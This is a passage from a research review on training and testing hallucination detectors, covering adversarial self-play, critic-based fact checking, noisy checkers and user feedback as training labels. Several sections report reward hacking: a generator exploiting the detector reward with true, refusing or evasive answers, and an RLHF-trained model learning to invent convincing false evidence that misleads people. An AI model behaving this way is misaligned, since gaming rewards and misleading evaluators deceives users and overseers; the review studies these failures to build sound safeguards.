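In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that scores on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. They also describe a compromise between the two, which is to make a model produce its own errors, for example by asking it a question while withholding the text that answers it. The errors are then in the model's own words, but they are mostly the kind that missing text produces.

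### A generator that learns from the detector

*Hallucination Self-Play*, by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), trains one model to write false answers and another to detect them, both starting from the same base model. In one version, the researchers first finetuned the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked the unsupported parts. They gave the generator no examples, only an instruction to read a question with some passages and write a plausible answer that contradicted the passages or added to them. They then trained the two models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned.

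To score a false answer, the researchers ran the detector on it ten times with some randomness in its output. The generator's reward was one minus the share of runs in which the detector flagged the answer, so an answer flagged once earned 0.9 and one flagged in all ten runs earned 0. An answer that was never flagged also earned 0, an exception to the formula, because the detector can learn only if it sometimes succeeds.

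The generator can exploit this reward by writing a true answer. If the detector flags it by chance in one run out of ten, the generator earns 0.9. The answer then enters the detector's training data labeled "hallucinated", and the detector learns to flag correct statements.

Yang and colleagues closed the loophole by using questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies the correct answers. A response could earn the reward only if it left out the correct answer, including other names for it, or if it mentioned a person, place or other entity found in neither the question nor the passages.

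The generator then began to refuse or to write empty answers, which also lack the correct answer. In one example, the question asks what year a chemist died. Saying that he was active in the mid-19th century avoids the question without making a false claim, as giving the wrong year would. The researchers used keywords to find refusals and the base model to find evasive answers, and gave both a reward of −1.

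They tested these precautions on 500 new questions and read ten responses from each version of the generator, too few for a precise rate. Nine of the ten contained a real error with all the precautions, seven without the penalty for empty answers, and none without the two checks. Yet all 500 responses from the version without the checks earned a reward. Their average reward was 1.0, which the formula can't produce with ten runs, so the rule about undetected errors may not have applied to that version. The precautions were strict, since only 91 of the 500 responses from the full version earned a positive reward.

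The checks would also reject the swapped groups. Suppose the question is how many treated patients had a stroke. The correct answer, 12, still appears in the swapped sentence, now attached to the controls, and the sentence names nothing new. The generator would earn no reward for it, however well it fooled the detector. The checks therefore push the generator away from errors that put a real number in the wrong place, the kind that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found most often. Developers could add such swaps with a simple program.

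### How well the self-trained detector did

The researchers trained the detector on a mix of the generator's false answers and answers that the base model had written while trying to follow the passages. They rewarded the detector for each correct verdict. They then tested it on errors that people had labelled, so the results measure more than its ability to catch the generator's errors.

The RAGTruth scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. One round of self-play raised the score of a finetuned Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9 to 80.5 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.3 to 78.4, mainly because the models caught more of the errors. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 74.5 when asked to reason first.

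The team also trained a detector to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. RAGTruth didn't include such reasoning, so they had the base model produce it and kept the attempts that found all the marked errors. After finetuning on these, the detector scored 67.4. Reinforcement learning on the human labels raised this to 70.1, and three rounds of self-play raised it to 74.3, about level with GPT-4o. But the same base model had scored 78.9 after ordinary finetuning on the human labels, without written reasoning. Self-play can get more from a set of human labels, but this experiment doesn't show that it can replace them.

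The second test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets from different fields. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, averaged 82.5 before self-play, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and FaithLens, a specialised detector trained on a much larger model's reasoning, averaged 86.4. The self-play detector improved on unfamiliar material, but its score on the relabelled RAGTruth part of the test, the kind of material it had started with, fell from 93.5 to 88.1.

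Yang and colleagues repeated this experiment with a generator that never learned. The detector scored 83.3 after one round, almost as well as with the learning generator, but fell to 73.6 after the second. The second round therefore made the detector worse, whereas one might expect a fixed generator only to stop helping once the detector can catch its errors. Perhaps the detector adapted to that generator's errors and became worse at catching others. A developer who stopped after the first round would have seen little difference between the two methods.

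### Checking only the most doubtful claim

A detector's verdicts can guide the assistant's training, but an answer with 30 claims needs 30 verdicts. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a critic to pick one claim in each answer that is likely to be false, and an external checker rules on that claim. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. If the claim is true, the rewards are reversed.

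The method is based on a score, *R(q, a, c)*, which is 1 if claim *c* in answer *a* to question *q* is true and 0 if it is false. The product of the scores for all the claims in an answer is 1 if the answer is completely correct and 0 otherwise. Because each score is either 0 or 1, this product equals the smallest score. Making completely correct answers more likely therefore means raising the expected score of the worst claim.

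Finding the worst claim would normally mean checking them all. *RLAC* leaves the search to the critic, *C*, while the writing model, *W*, tries to leave it nothing to find:

> max over *W*, min over *C*, of the expected value of *R(q, a, c)*

*W* chooses the answer to make this value high, and *C* chooses the claim to make it low. If *C* always finds a false claim when there is one, checking the claim it chooses is enough to determine whether the whole answer is correct.

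A real critic will miss some errors, which makes the reward less exact but in one way more informative. With a perfect critic, an answer with one false claim and an answer with five would both earn 0. If the critic instead picked one of an answer's 20 claims at random, the first answer would fail 5% of the time and the second 25%. The writing model would then earn a higher reward on average for removing some of its errors, even if others remained.

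The critic could also cheat by reporting a false claim that the answer didn't contain. Wu and colleagues required it to give the sentence number and state the false claim in at most eight words. The checker looked up the claim only after a separate test confirmed that the sentence contained it.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

The main factual experiment used short biographies of people from a Wikipedia dataset, 120 for training and 50 for testing. The writing model and the critic both started as copies of Qwen3-8B in one version and Qwen3-4B in another. In each round, the writing model wrote ten biographies of each person, and the critic named four suspect claims in each biography, for a total of 4,800 checks. Naming several claims let the critic learn from both its correct and incorrect guesses. The researchers turned the results into preference pairs and trained both models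 with DPO.

As the checker they used part of FactScore, a program that splits a text into small factual claims and looks each one up in Wikipedia. The FactScore of a biography is the share of its claims that pass. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies:

| Training method | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
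| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| All claims checked (FactTune) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Suspect claims checked (RLAC) | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

*RLAC* did slightly better than FactTune, which checks every claim in each biography, with less than a fifth as many checks. The difference was only 0.022 across 50 biographies, and the *RLAC* biographies contained slightly fewer true claims, so the reduction in checks is the stronger result. FactTune used 4.4 times as many checks as *RLAC* for four-sentence biographies and 5.7 times as many for eight-sentence ones. Longer answers contain more claims there is no reason to doubt. These counts leave out the computation needed to train and run the critic.

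Training on 120 people can't have taught the model much about the 50 others. The number of claims per biography fell from about 34 to 27, and nearly all the claims that disappeared were false. The model presumably learned to leave out the kinds of details it tends to get wrong, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to read a source carefully.

In the early rounds, the critic often flagged trivial or nonexistent errors, and the writing model's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before it began to rise.

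### When the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B against a frozen critic, which was not updated during training. The model's FactScore was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the learning critic (0.817). But with the frozen critic it wrote only 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while with the learning critic it wrote 21.6. False claims fell from 12.1 to 3.8 with the frozen critic and to 4.8 with the learning critic.

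The researchers call the frozen critic's higher score superficial. That seems a little harsh, since its biographies contained fewer false claims, and some users would accept a shorter answer in return. The better evidence against freezing the critic is that, by the end of training, about 81% of the claims it flagged as suspect were true, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

The same happened in an experiment on computer code, where the critic proposes an input that should make a program fail. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's inputs that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic kept proposing small variations on earlier tests. The final programs differed less: 92.1% passed a standard set of tests after training with the frozen critic, and 93.3% passed after training with the learning critic.

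*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also reports that a frozen critic's advice to AI agents lost value as the agents improved. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) says this can happen because a stronger model no longer needs some of the old advice and can now act on advice that was once too difficult for it. Both papers therefore train the critic alongside the model and judge the critic by whether its criticism improves the result.

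Together with the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw, this is fairly good evidence that a fixed adversary becomes less useful as training continues. That conclusion also fits the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which people wrote statements against a model that kept changing. How quickly the decline happens seems to vary a lot. Yang's fixed generator was harmful by the second round, while the frozen critic still produced a large improvement over no training at all.

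### Mistakes in the checker

A critic in training only proposes claims, and the checker decides which ones count as false. The critic and the model it critiques both learn from those decisions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, Qwen3-4B finished with a FactScore of 0.607, slightly below its score of 0.619 before training.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits this result. According to the theory, the effect of training depends on the share of correct answers that a checker rewards minus the share of wrong answers that it rewards. If the difference is positive, training makes correct answers more common, and a noisier checker only slows this down. If it is zero, as with random verdicts, the model drifts without improving. If it is negative, the model gets worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained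 a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

By this measure, even the peer-review detector, which raises many false alarms, looks usable. If training rewarded every answer the detector didn't flag, it would reward 78% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random mistakes in the rewards affect training, also with Python programs. When they reversed the rewards for a random 20% of the groups of answers, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained with correct rewards. At 30% the loss was about two points, though the margins of error allow for somewhat larger losses. When they used a language model as the checker instead of real tests, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and to 0.704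 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two checkers differed in more than their error rates.

A checker's random mistakes partly cancel out, because it punishes an answer on one occasion and rewards a similar one on the next, but its consistent mistakes don't. If a checker only looks for a number somewhere in the cited paper, the difference in Rad's theory is zero for claims that swap two groups, however well the checker does on everything else. If such a false claim also makes an answer more appealing in some other way that the training rewards, nothing in the training will discourage it. The peer-review detector's false alarms could do similar harm if they consistently fell on accurate quotations of exaggerated claims, because an assistant trained with it would learn to avoid such quotations.

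In self-play, the known answers and the search for new names determine which errors the detector is trained on, but the final tests used human labels, so a flaw in the checks could show up as a poor result. In the biography experiment, FactScore both supplied the verdicts during training and graded the test. If the writing model had learned to make false claims that FactScore tends to accept, its score would still have risen. FactTune was also trained with FactScore, so comparing its score with the writing model's is fairer than relying on either score alone.

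### From biographies to research questions

Biographies suit this kind of training because they consist largely of short, separate facts, such as a date or place of birth, and one encyclopedia covers most of these facts. Research questions are often about papers that no encyclopedia describes. The 43% in the stroke trial depends on two other numbers, and a checker that looked for it in the paper might not find it. Other trials may also have conflicting results, and then no single source can settle whether the drug works.

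The Wikipedia check also doesn't measure faithfulness, since the model wrote from memory without citing anything. For a research assistant, the checker would have to open the cited paper and compare it with the claim. That takes longer than an encyclopedia lookup, so checking only a few claims would save more time.

The critic would need the paper too. In the biography experiment, the critic was instructed to rely on its existing knowledge. This works for a famous person's birthplace, but a critic without information about the stroke trial would have no basis for questioning the claim that the drug halved the risk, because that result is plausible. If the critic has to read every cited paper to pick out suspicious claims, some of the saving is lost.

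Omissions are harder to fit into either method. The critic can only flag claims that appear in the answer, which stops it from inventing errors but also from objecting to what was left out. In self-play, an answer that drops a caveat usually still contains the correct answer and names nothing new, so it earns no reward. Yet dropping a caveat is an easy way to overstate the evidence, and the systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested often overstated it. The older method of planting errors has an advantage here, because a developer who deletes "in one trial of 200 people" from a correct answer knows exactly what is missing and can train a detector to notice the omission.

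## Turning user reports into labelled errors

Developers can only plant the kinds of mistakes they think of. Users find others, because they ask their own questions and sometimes know a paper better than anyone the developer could hire. But a model can't learn much from a complaint such as "that is the control group" until someone works out what "that" refers to, whether the user is right and what the answer should have been.

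According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI collected ChatGPT data "flagged by users as being not factual", along with additional labelled comparisons that it used to train its reward models. It also reviewed flagged answers and, where it could, compiled a set of correct facts for testing the model. For answers that were supposed to rely on a supplied text, OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of users to list the hallucinations in the model's own answer. GPT-4 then rewrote the answer and checked it again. If it then found no hallucinations, OpenAI used the two versions as a preference pair.

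With both methods, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. OpenAI did not publish how many answers users had flagged, how many of the flags were correct or how much of the gain came from the flags.

### From a complaint to a training example

Suppose a user asks how many treated patients in the stroke trial had a stroke, and the assistant answers:

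> The trial compared 100 treated patients with 100 controls. Of the treated patients, 21 had a stroke.

The user replies, "that is the control group".

**The developer should save the question, answer and sources with each report.** Without the answer, nobody can tell what a user meant by "that's wrong". The developer also needs the exact text the assistant retrieved, because the model may not have caused the error. If the software scrambled the columns of a table while extracting it from a PDF, the model may have reported its input correctly, and the developer should fix the software.

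*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA turns user reports into labelled errors for NVInfo, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents and cites them. For each answer, the system stores the question, any rewording of it, the search results, the prompts, the model's reasoning and the response. In the first three months, employees gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. One of these employees had asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada had, and the team found from the stored records that the system had looked in holiday calendars instead of company policies, an error that training the model to write better answers would not have fixed.

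**Finding the disputed claim.** In the trial example, "that" can only mean the 21 strokes. But a long report may contain 30 claims, and a thumbs-down on the whole report doesn't show which one the user disputes. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that has feedback buttons on each section of a report. When a user gives a section a thumbs-down, developers could have a critic pick the most doubtful claim in it, though the user may have objected to a different one.

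Labelling should separate factual corrections from preferences. The same user might have put both in one message: "that is the control group, and can you make it a table?" In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model split such messages and compare each part with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, and a "Spec" if it is a compatible but optional refinement. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null". Here the correction is a Fix and the table is a Spec.

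A Fix can concern a factual error or another problem, such as a length limit that the answer ignored. Developers who want only factual errors need a narrower test, such as whether the complaint can be checked against a source.

Some users also complain about correct abstentions. Someone who asks how well a drug worked in women may give a thumbs-down when the assistant correctly replies that the paper doesn't report this. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, warns of a similar problem with users who react badly when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. This may not matter much in general chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers in two large collections of conversations, and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others. But a research assistant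 trained on trap questions should abstain more often than that, and training it on unchecked complaints could undo some of what it learned.

To check the claim, the checker opens the paper and finds 12 strokes among the treated patients and 21 among the controls, so the user is right. If the user had been looking at a different paper, the original answer would stand. The developer should leave the case out if the paper is unavailable or ambiguous.

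A language model can do a first pass at labelling user reports, but NVIDIA's experience is a reason to have its labels checked. A model there flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong part of the company's documents, and only 32 of these were real errors. Shukla and colleagues report that the model detected such errors at a rate of 77%, but this is also the share of its flags that were wrong, so the figure may be a mistake.

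**Write the correction.** The user pointed out the error without giving the right number, so the checker has to supply it:

> The trial compared 100 treated patients with 100 controls. Of the treated patients, 12 had a stroke.

Only one number has changed. Li and colleagues warn that models asked to rewrite an answer tend to change its organisation, detail or style as well, and that training would then teach those changes. This is one reason their method learns directly from the user's message. A minimal correction gives a preference pair as clean as one made with a planted error, and the assistant really made the error. Any claims that depend on the wrong number must also change. If the assistant had gone on to say that the drug raised the risk of stroke, correcting only the 21 would make the answer contradict itself.

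Duplicates and personal data should be removed from the reports. If 50 users report the same sentence, 50 copies of the correction would give it far too much weight in training. Copies that end up in both the training and test sets would also make the test too easy. NVIDIA's team started with 761 examples for the part of the system that decides where to look, and had 685 after removing duplicates. The number of people who reported an error is still worth recording, since several independent complaints are more likely to be right than one.

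Reports may also contain private material, such as a patient's history or part of an unpublished manuscript. Before releasing logs from users who had opted in, Haddad and colleagues removed the queries in which a model detected personal information (less than 1% of the total) and replaced report identifiers with scrambled codes. NVIDIA's privacy rules restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which limited what its team could analyse. Reports about published papers are easier to clean. In the stroke trial example, the developer can delete everything about the user and keep the question, the paper and the correction.

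NVIDIA's results were modest. After finetuning on the cleaned examples, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the right place to look 96% of the time, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, so the system became faster and cheaper but no more accurate at this step. Finetuning a model to reword questions raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the team had generated the 5,000 training and test examples from four real errors. Errors at these two steps accounted for less than 9% of the thumbs-down, and the team left the rest under "other errors".

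### Thumbs, written flags and follow-up messages

Few users rate answers, even though clicking a thumb takes only a second. Asta's users rated fewer than 2% of reports. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google and found ratings on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. NVIDIA's employees gave 1,224 ratings in three months, or roughly 5% of answers if they asked the 2,000 questions a week that the company reports.

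The people who click thumbs up or down may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, notes this about its own rating data, in which about three quarters of the ratings were thumbs up in late 2024. At NVIDIA, 60% were thumbs up.

Written flags are even rarer than thumb ratings. NVInfo's form covers the usefulness of the sources and the relevance, clarity and completeness of the answer. According to Shukla and colleagues, most users leave only a thumb rating, and some of those who comment name the wrong cause. A written flag can still point the checker to a particular claim or source.

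Users also complain in their next message, without using a feedback form. Nam and colleagues had a language model look for positive or negative sentiment in developers' follow-up messages. It found some in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings, and about seven in eight of these were negative. The researchers suggest that users often have to point out a problem to get a better answer, but don't need to send praise. The balance of positive and negative feedback therefore depends heavily on whether it comes from ratings or messages, and neither source measures how often an assistant is right.

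Sentiment is also a poor guide to factual errors. The same researchers note that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. A useful correction, such as "That is the control group", can also show no obvious emotion.

The number of follow-up messages that count as feedback depends on the definition of feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) counted 38,992 conversations with feedback out of 1.02 million with ChatGPT, or 3.9%, and turned such conversations into 20,281 preference samples. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this count in *Feedback by Design* and note that the feedback was often as brief as "wrong".

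Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations from the same collection by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted rephrased questions and requests for missing information as feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. Finding feedback automatically is also hard. In all the conversations they had labelled, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback.

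Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the content of a complaint matters. They used a model to insert four kinds of error into answers to 500 hard questions, largely about software, mathematics and logic. The errors were reversed causes, omissions, swapped names or numbers, and reversed logical conditions. Gemini 3 Flash, a large Google model, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user comment.

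Without a comment, Gemini fixed 86% of the errors and Qwen 49%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of comment added:

| Simulated comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |
| What is wrong | +6 | +17 |
| How to fix it | +9 | +32 |

A thumbs-down is at best like the first kind of comment. The comment "That is the control group" is closer to the second, because it identifies the error but doesn't give the number for the treated patients. The first two rows come from a smaller test, with 100 questions for each kind of error. All the simulated comments were correct, while a real thumbs-down may be mistaken or about something other than the facts.

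### The dispute over follow-up messages

Liu and colleagues tested whether real complaints make good training data. They collected conversations in which a user had responded negatively to an answer, then used GPT-4o-mini to write a new answer to the earlier question. It wrote one version from scratch and the other after seeing the old answer and the user's complaint. They then finetuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on answers from 20,000 conversations for each version. They did this separately for two collections of conversations, which gave four comparisons between the versions.

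Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions scored out of 10. The largest gain was from 5.8 to 6.3. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions from real users, they made the results worse in all four comparisons, in one case lowering the score from 52 to 32. Vicuna ended up slightly below the 26 it had scored before any finetuning. Mistral still improved greatly over its starting score, but it improved even more with answers written from scratch, so the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model.

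Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely. For example, if one user asks for a table after getting a plain answer, training on the revised answer may teach the model to give tables to people who don't want them. They did not try to separate new requests like this one from corrections, or to check whether the users were right.

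Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered user feedback before using it. A model first picked out the negative feedback in real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash then classified each item by whether acting on it would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. A correction to a wrong fact would pass, but a user's later remark that a pasta recipe should have been vegan would not. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed. A person reviewed 165 of these classifications and judged 86% correct and 7% incorrect, but lacked the expertise to judge the rest.

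The two models then revised 1,000 real answers with and without the user's feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the issue the user had reported. With feedback, the share of issues fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The experiment involved no training, so it shows only that feedback helped the models revise the answers they were given.

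Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer directly, this time without access to the complaint. It usually preferred the revision written without feedback. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the issue, Gemini chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

One explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of answers with planted errors, it chose the corrected one 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix without help, and 72% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. The revisions written without feedback also tended to improve style more than content, and the judge seemed to reward that.

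This blind spot may have affected the earlier study, in which GPT-4 graded both benchmarks. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, a reward model given only the user's first question preferred the answers written with feedback just 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. But a blind spot in the grader doesn't easily explain why the same training helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench.

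The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than it appears from the fix rates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared human labels with the automatic decisions about what had been fixed, using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 real cases that people could assess.

On real conversations, the automatic check also measured whether the revision did what the user wanted, which isn't the same as being correct. If a user wrongly insisted that the 12 strokes were in the control group, a model that gave in would count as having fixed the answer. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible choices.

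The planted errors give firmer evidence that the judge can miss a correction, because the researchers knew what was wrong. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge chose that revision in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. It is safer for developers of a research assistant to check a corrected answer against the paper than to ask a model which of two answers is better.

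The two studies are compatible, since a good complaint can help a model repair an answer even though training on thousands of unsorted complaints can make a model worse. Neither study tested the full process of filtering reports, checking them against sources and then training on minimal corrections, so how much that would reduce factual errors is unknown.

### Precision and coverage

The value of reports depends on their precision, which is the share of reports that are right, and their coverage, which is the share of wrong answers that users report. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 contain a factual error. Users correctly report 100 of those errors and mistakenly report 190 correct answers:

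| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Correct answers | 190 | 94,810 | 95,000 |
| All answers | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |

Precision is 100 out of 290, or 34%, and coverage is 100 out of 5,000, or 2%. These rates are made up, but they show how users can be fairly good at noticing errors and still send mostly mistaken reports. A wrong answer is ten times as likely to be reported as a correct one, but there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

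If the developer trained on these reports without checking them, about two thirds of the "corrections" would teach the model to abandon a correct claim. Checking them is still worthwhile, because a checker will find 100 errors in the 290 reports, compared with about 15 in 290 answers chosen at random.

The absence of a report is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. Of the unreported answers, 4.9% are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so it would be a mistake to treat an answer as correct because nobody complained about it.

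Like question writers' label mistakes, mistaken user reports make up a larger share of the total as the assistant improves. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 answers were wrong and users behaved as before, precision would fall to 9%.

The share of errors that users report depends on what counts as a report. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp question-answering service with 96 users, judged about 9% of a sample of answers unacceptable because they were inaccurate or out of date. Users showed signs of doubt about a little over a third of these, but the study counted rephrasing a question or asking for another answer as a sign of doubt, so the share that drew explicit complaints must have been lower.

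Users often don't notice errors. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed an answer containing a factual error that contradicted its source, and only one spotted it.

Developers can't calculate coverage from reports alone, because they also need the total number of errors. They can estimate that total by checking a random sample of answers. In the example, checking 1,000 random answers would turn up about 50 errors, which suggests about 5,000 in total, compared with 100 confirmed reports. The sample would also contain kinds of error that no user had reported.

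## Errors that users miss, excuse or wrongly report

Users can report only the errors they notice, and people mostly ask a research assistant about things they don't know. User reports are therefore a biased sample of the assistant's errors. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors in a month: 100 dead links and 900 overstated findings. Users notice a dead link as soon as they click on it, and they report 20 of the 100. To notice an overstatement they would have to read the cited paper, and they report only five of the 900. Dead links then account for 20 of the 25 reports. If the developer trains on these reports until the assistant never cites a dead link, reports will fall by 80% but errors by only 10%.

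Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the mix stays the same. With ten times as many users, the developer would receive about 200 reports of dead links and 50 of overstatements.

### What users notice

In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor content quality, such as answers that were inconsistent or went against common sense. The claim that the stroke drug halved the risk is neither inconsistent nor against common sense, so users who rely on these signs could miss the error.

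For some questions, an error in the answer is almost impossible for the person asking to notice. A researcher who asks whether anyone has already studied an idea usually doesn't know the literature on it. Zyskind found that models often wrongly claimed that an existing paper came close to answering such a question, even in a test that supplied the papers. A user who believed such a claim might drop a promising project and would have no reason to report an error.

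Citations are supposed to help users check an answer, but many users may take them as a sign that it is correct. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) let people put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants at once and vote for the better answer. Across about 12,650 votes collected in seven weeks, longer answers tended to do better (an estimated association of 0.33, where zero means none), and so did answers with more citations (0.21).

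For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. The number of supporting citations had a score of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had almost the same score, 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims made no clear difference.

These are only associations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because the assistant searched more thoroughly or wrote a better answer in other ways. The votes weren't random, since three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. But the simplest explanation is that most voters didn't open the links. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour citations whether or not they supported the answer's claims.

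Long lists of sources can mislead in the same way. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search assistants and deep-research systems, found that systems that listed many links often didn't cite them in the text. At the time, 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's deep-research mode had no support in the system's own sources.

### When the judge can't see the source

If people reward answers that look right, training may make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The reward came from models that imitated human judgements. People had three minutes to read a story and an argument from the model, either before or after this training, and decide which answer was correct.

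People accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. With a second reward model, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. The share of answers that were correct hardly changed. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics that one person cited as a reason to agree with a wrong answer.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on much of this. They found from the code that the reward models were never given the stories. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

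They reran the experiment for one of the reward models, this time with the full stories, a newer Llama model and an instruction to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story text again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the test with people.

The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where labellers can usually see what they need. Its faulty set-up is closer to a user rating a summary without opening the paper. The rerun gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model in training, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Even so, its result is a good reason to show the source to whoever decides the reward.

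### Expert panels and questions about one claim

Experts know more about what a paper should say, but they also miss errors they aren't looking for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center to judge an assistant's answers about their own papers. Each expert chose three papers and wrote 12 questions about them. On a first reading, all ten noticed places where the assistant had misunderstood a paper, but only one noticed a fabricated citation detail, and only because the assistant had got that expert's own name wrong.

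The experts then went through a list of questions about specific kinds of error. According to the study's table, eight of them now found fabricated citation details, although the text names only five. The assistant used Mixtral, an older open model, so current systems would probably make fewer such errors. The experts also had more time by the second pass, which may explain some of the difference. The study had no comparison group of non-experts, so it doesn't measure how much expertise helped.

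Developers may get better reports by paying a small panel of experts to review answers in their own fields than by waiting for complaints. They should give the experts a list of errors to look for, including ones that users rarely report, such as missing caveats.

Developers can also ask ordinary users about a single claim. "Was this answer helpful?" invites a judgement of the whole report, including its tone and layout. A narrower question might be:

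> The answer says the drug halved the number of strokes. The paper reports 12 strokes among 100 treated patients and 21 among 100 controls. Does the paper support the answer?

Someone who knows nothing about strokes can answer this question. The developer also chooses which claim to ask about, so the results no longer depend on what users notice. They still depend on who answers, and users would probably start ignoring such questions if they came often.

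### Thanks for failed work

Some users know that an assistant has failed and thank it anyway. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. In each of 127 simulated runs of up to a year, a small language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 tasks a day. In nearly all the runs, it was also finetuned at night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. The tasks were online shopping and customer service, not factual questions, and all the users were simulated.

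On the shopping tasks, the model started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew which purchases had really succeeded, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. In other runs, the judge was a second small model that saw only the request and the shopper's reaction. One shopper, for whom the assistant had bought nothing, wrote:

> That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!

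The shopper then left. The judge gave this reaction the highest score, and the failed attempt became a training example. In three of five runs, the model learned from polite messages like this on the first night. Its score was between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

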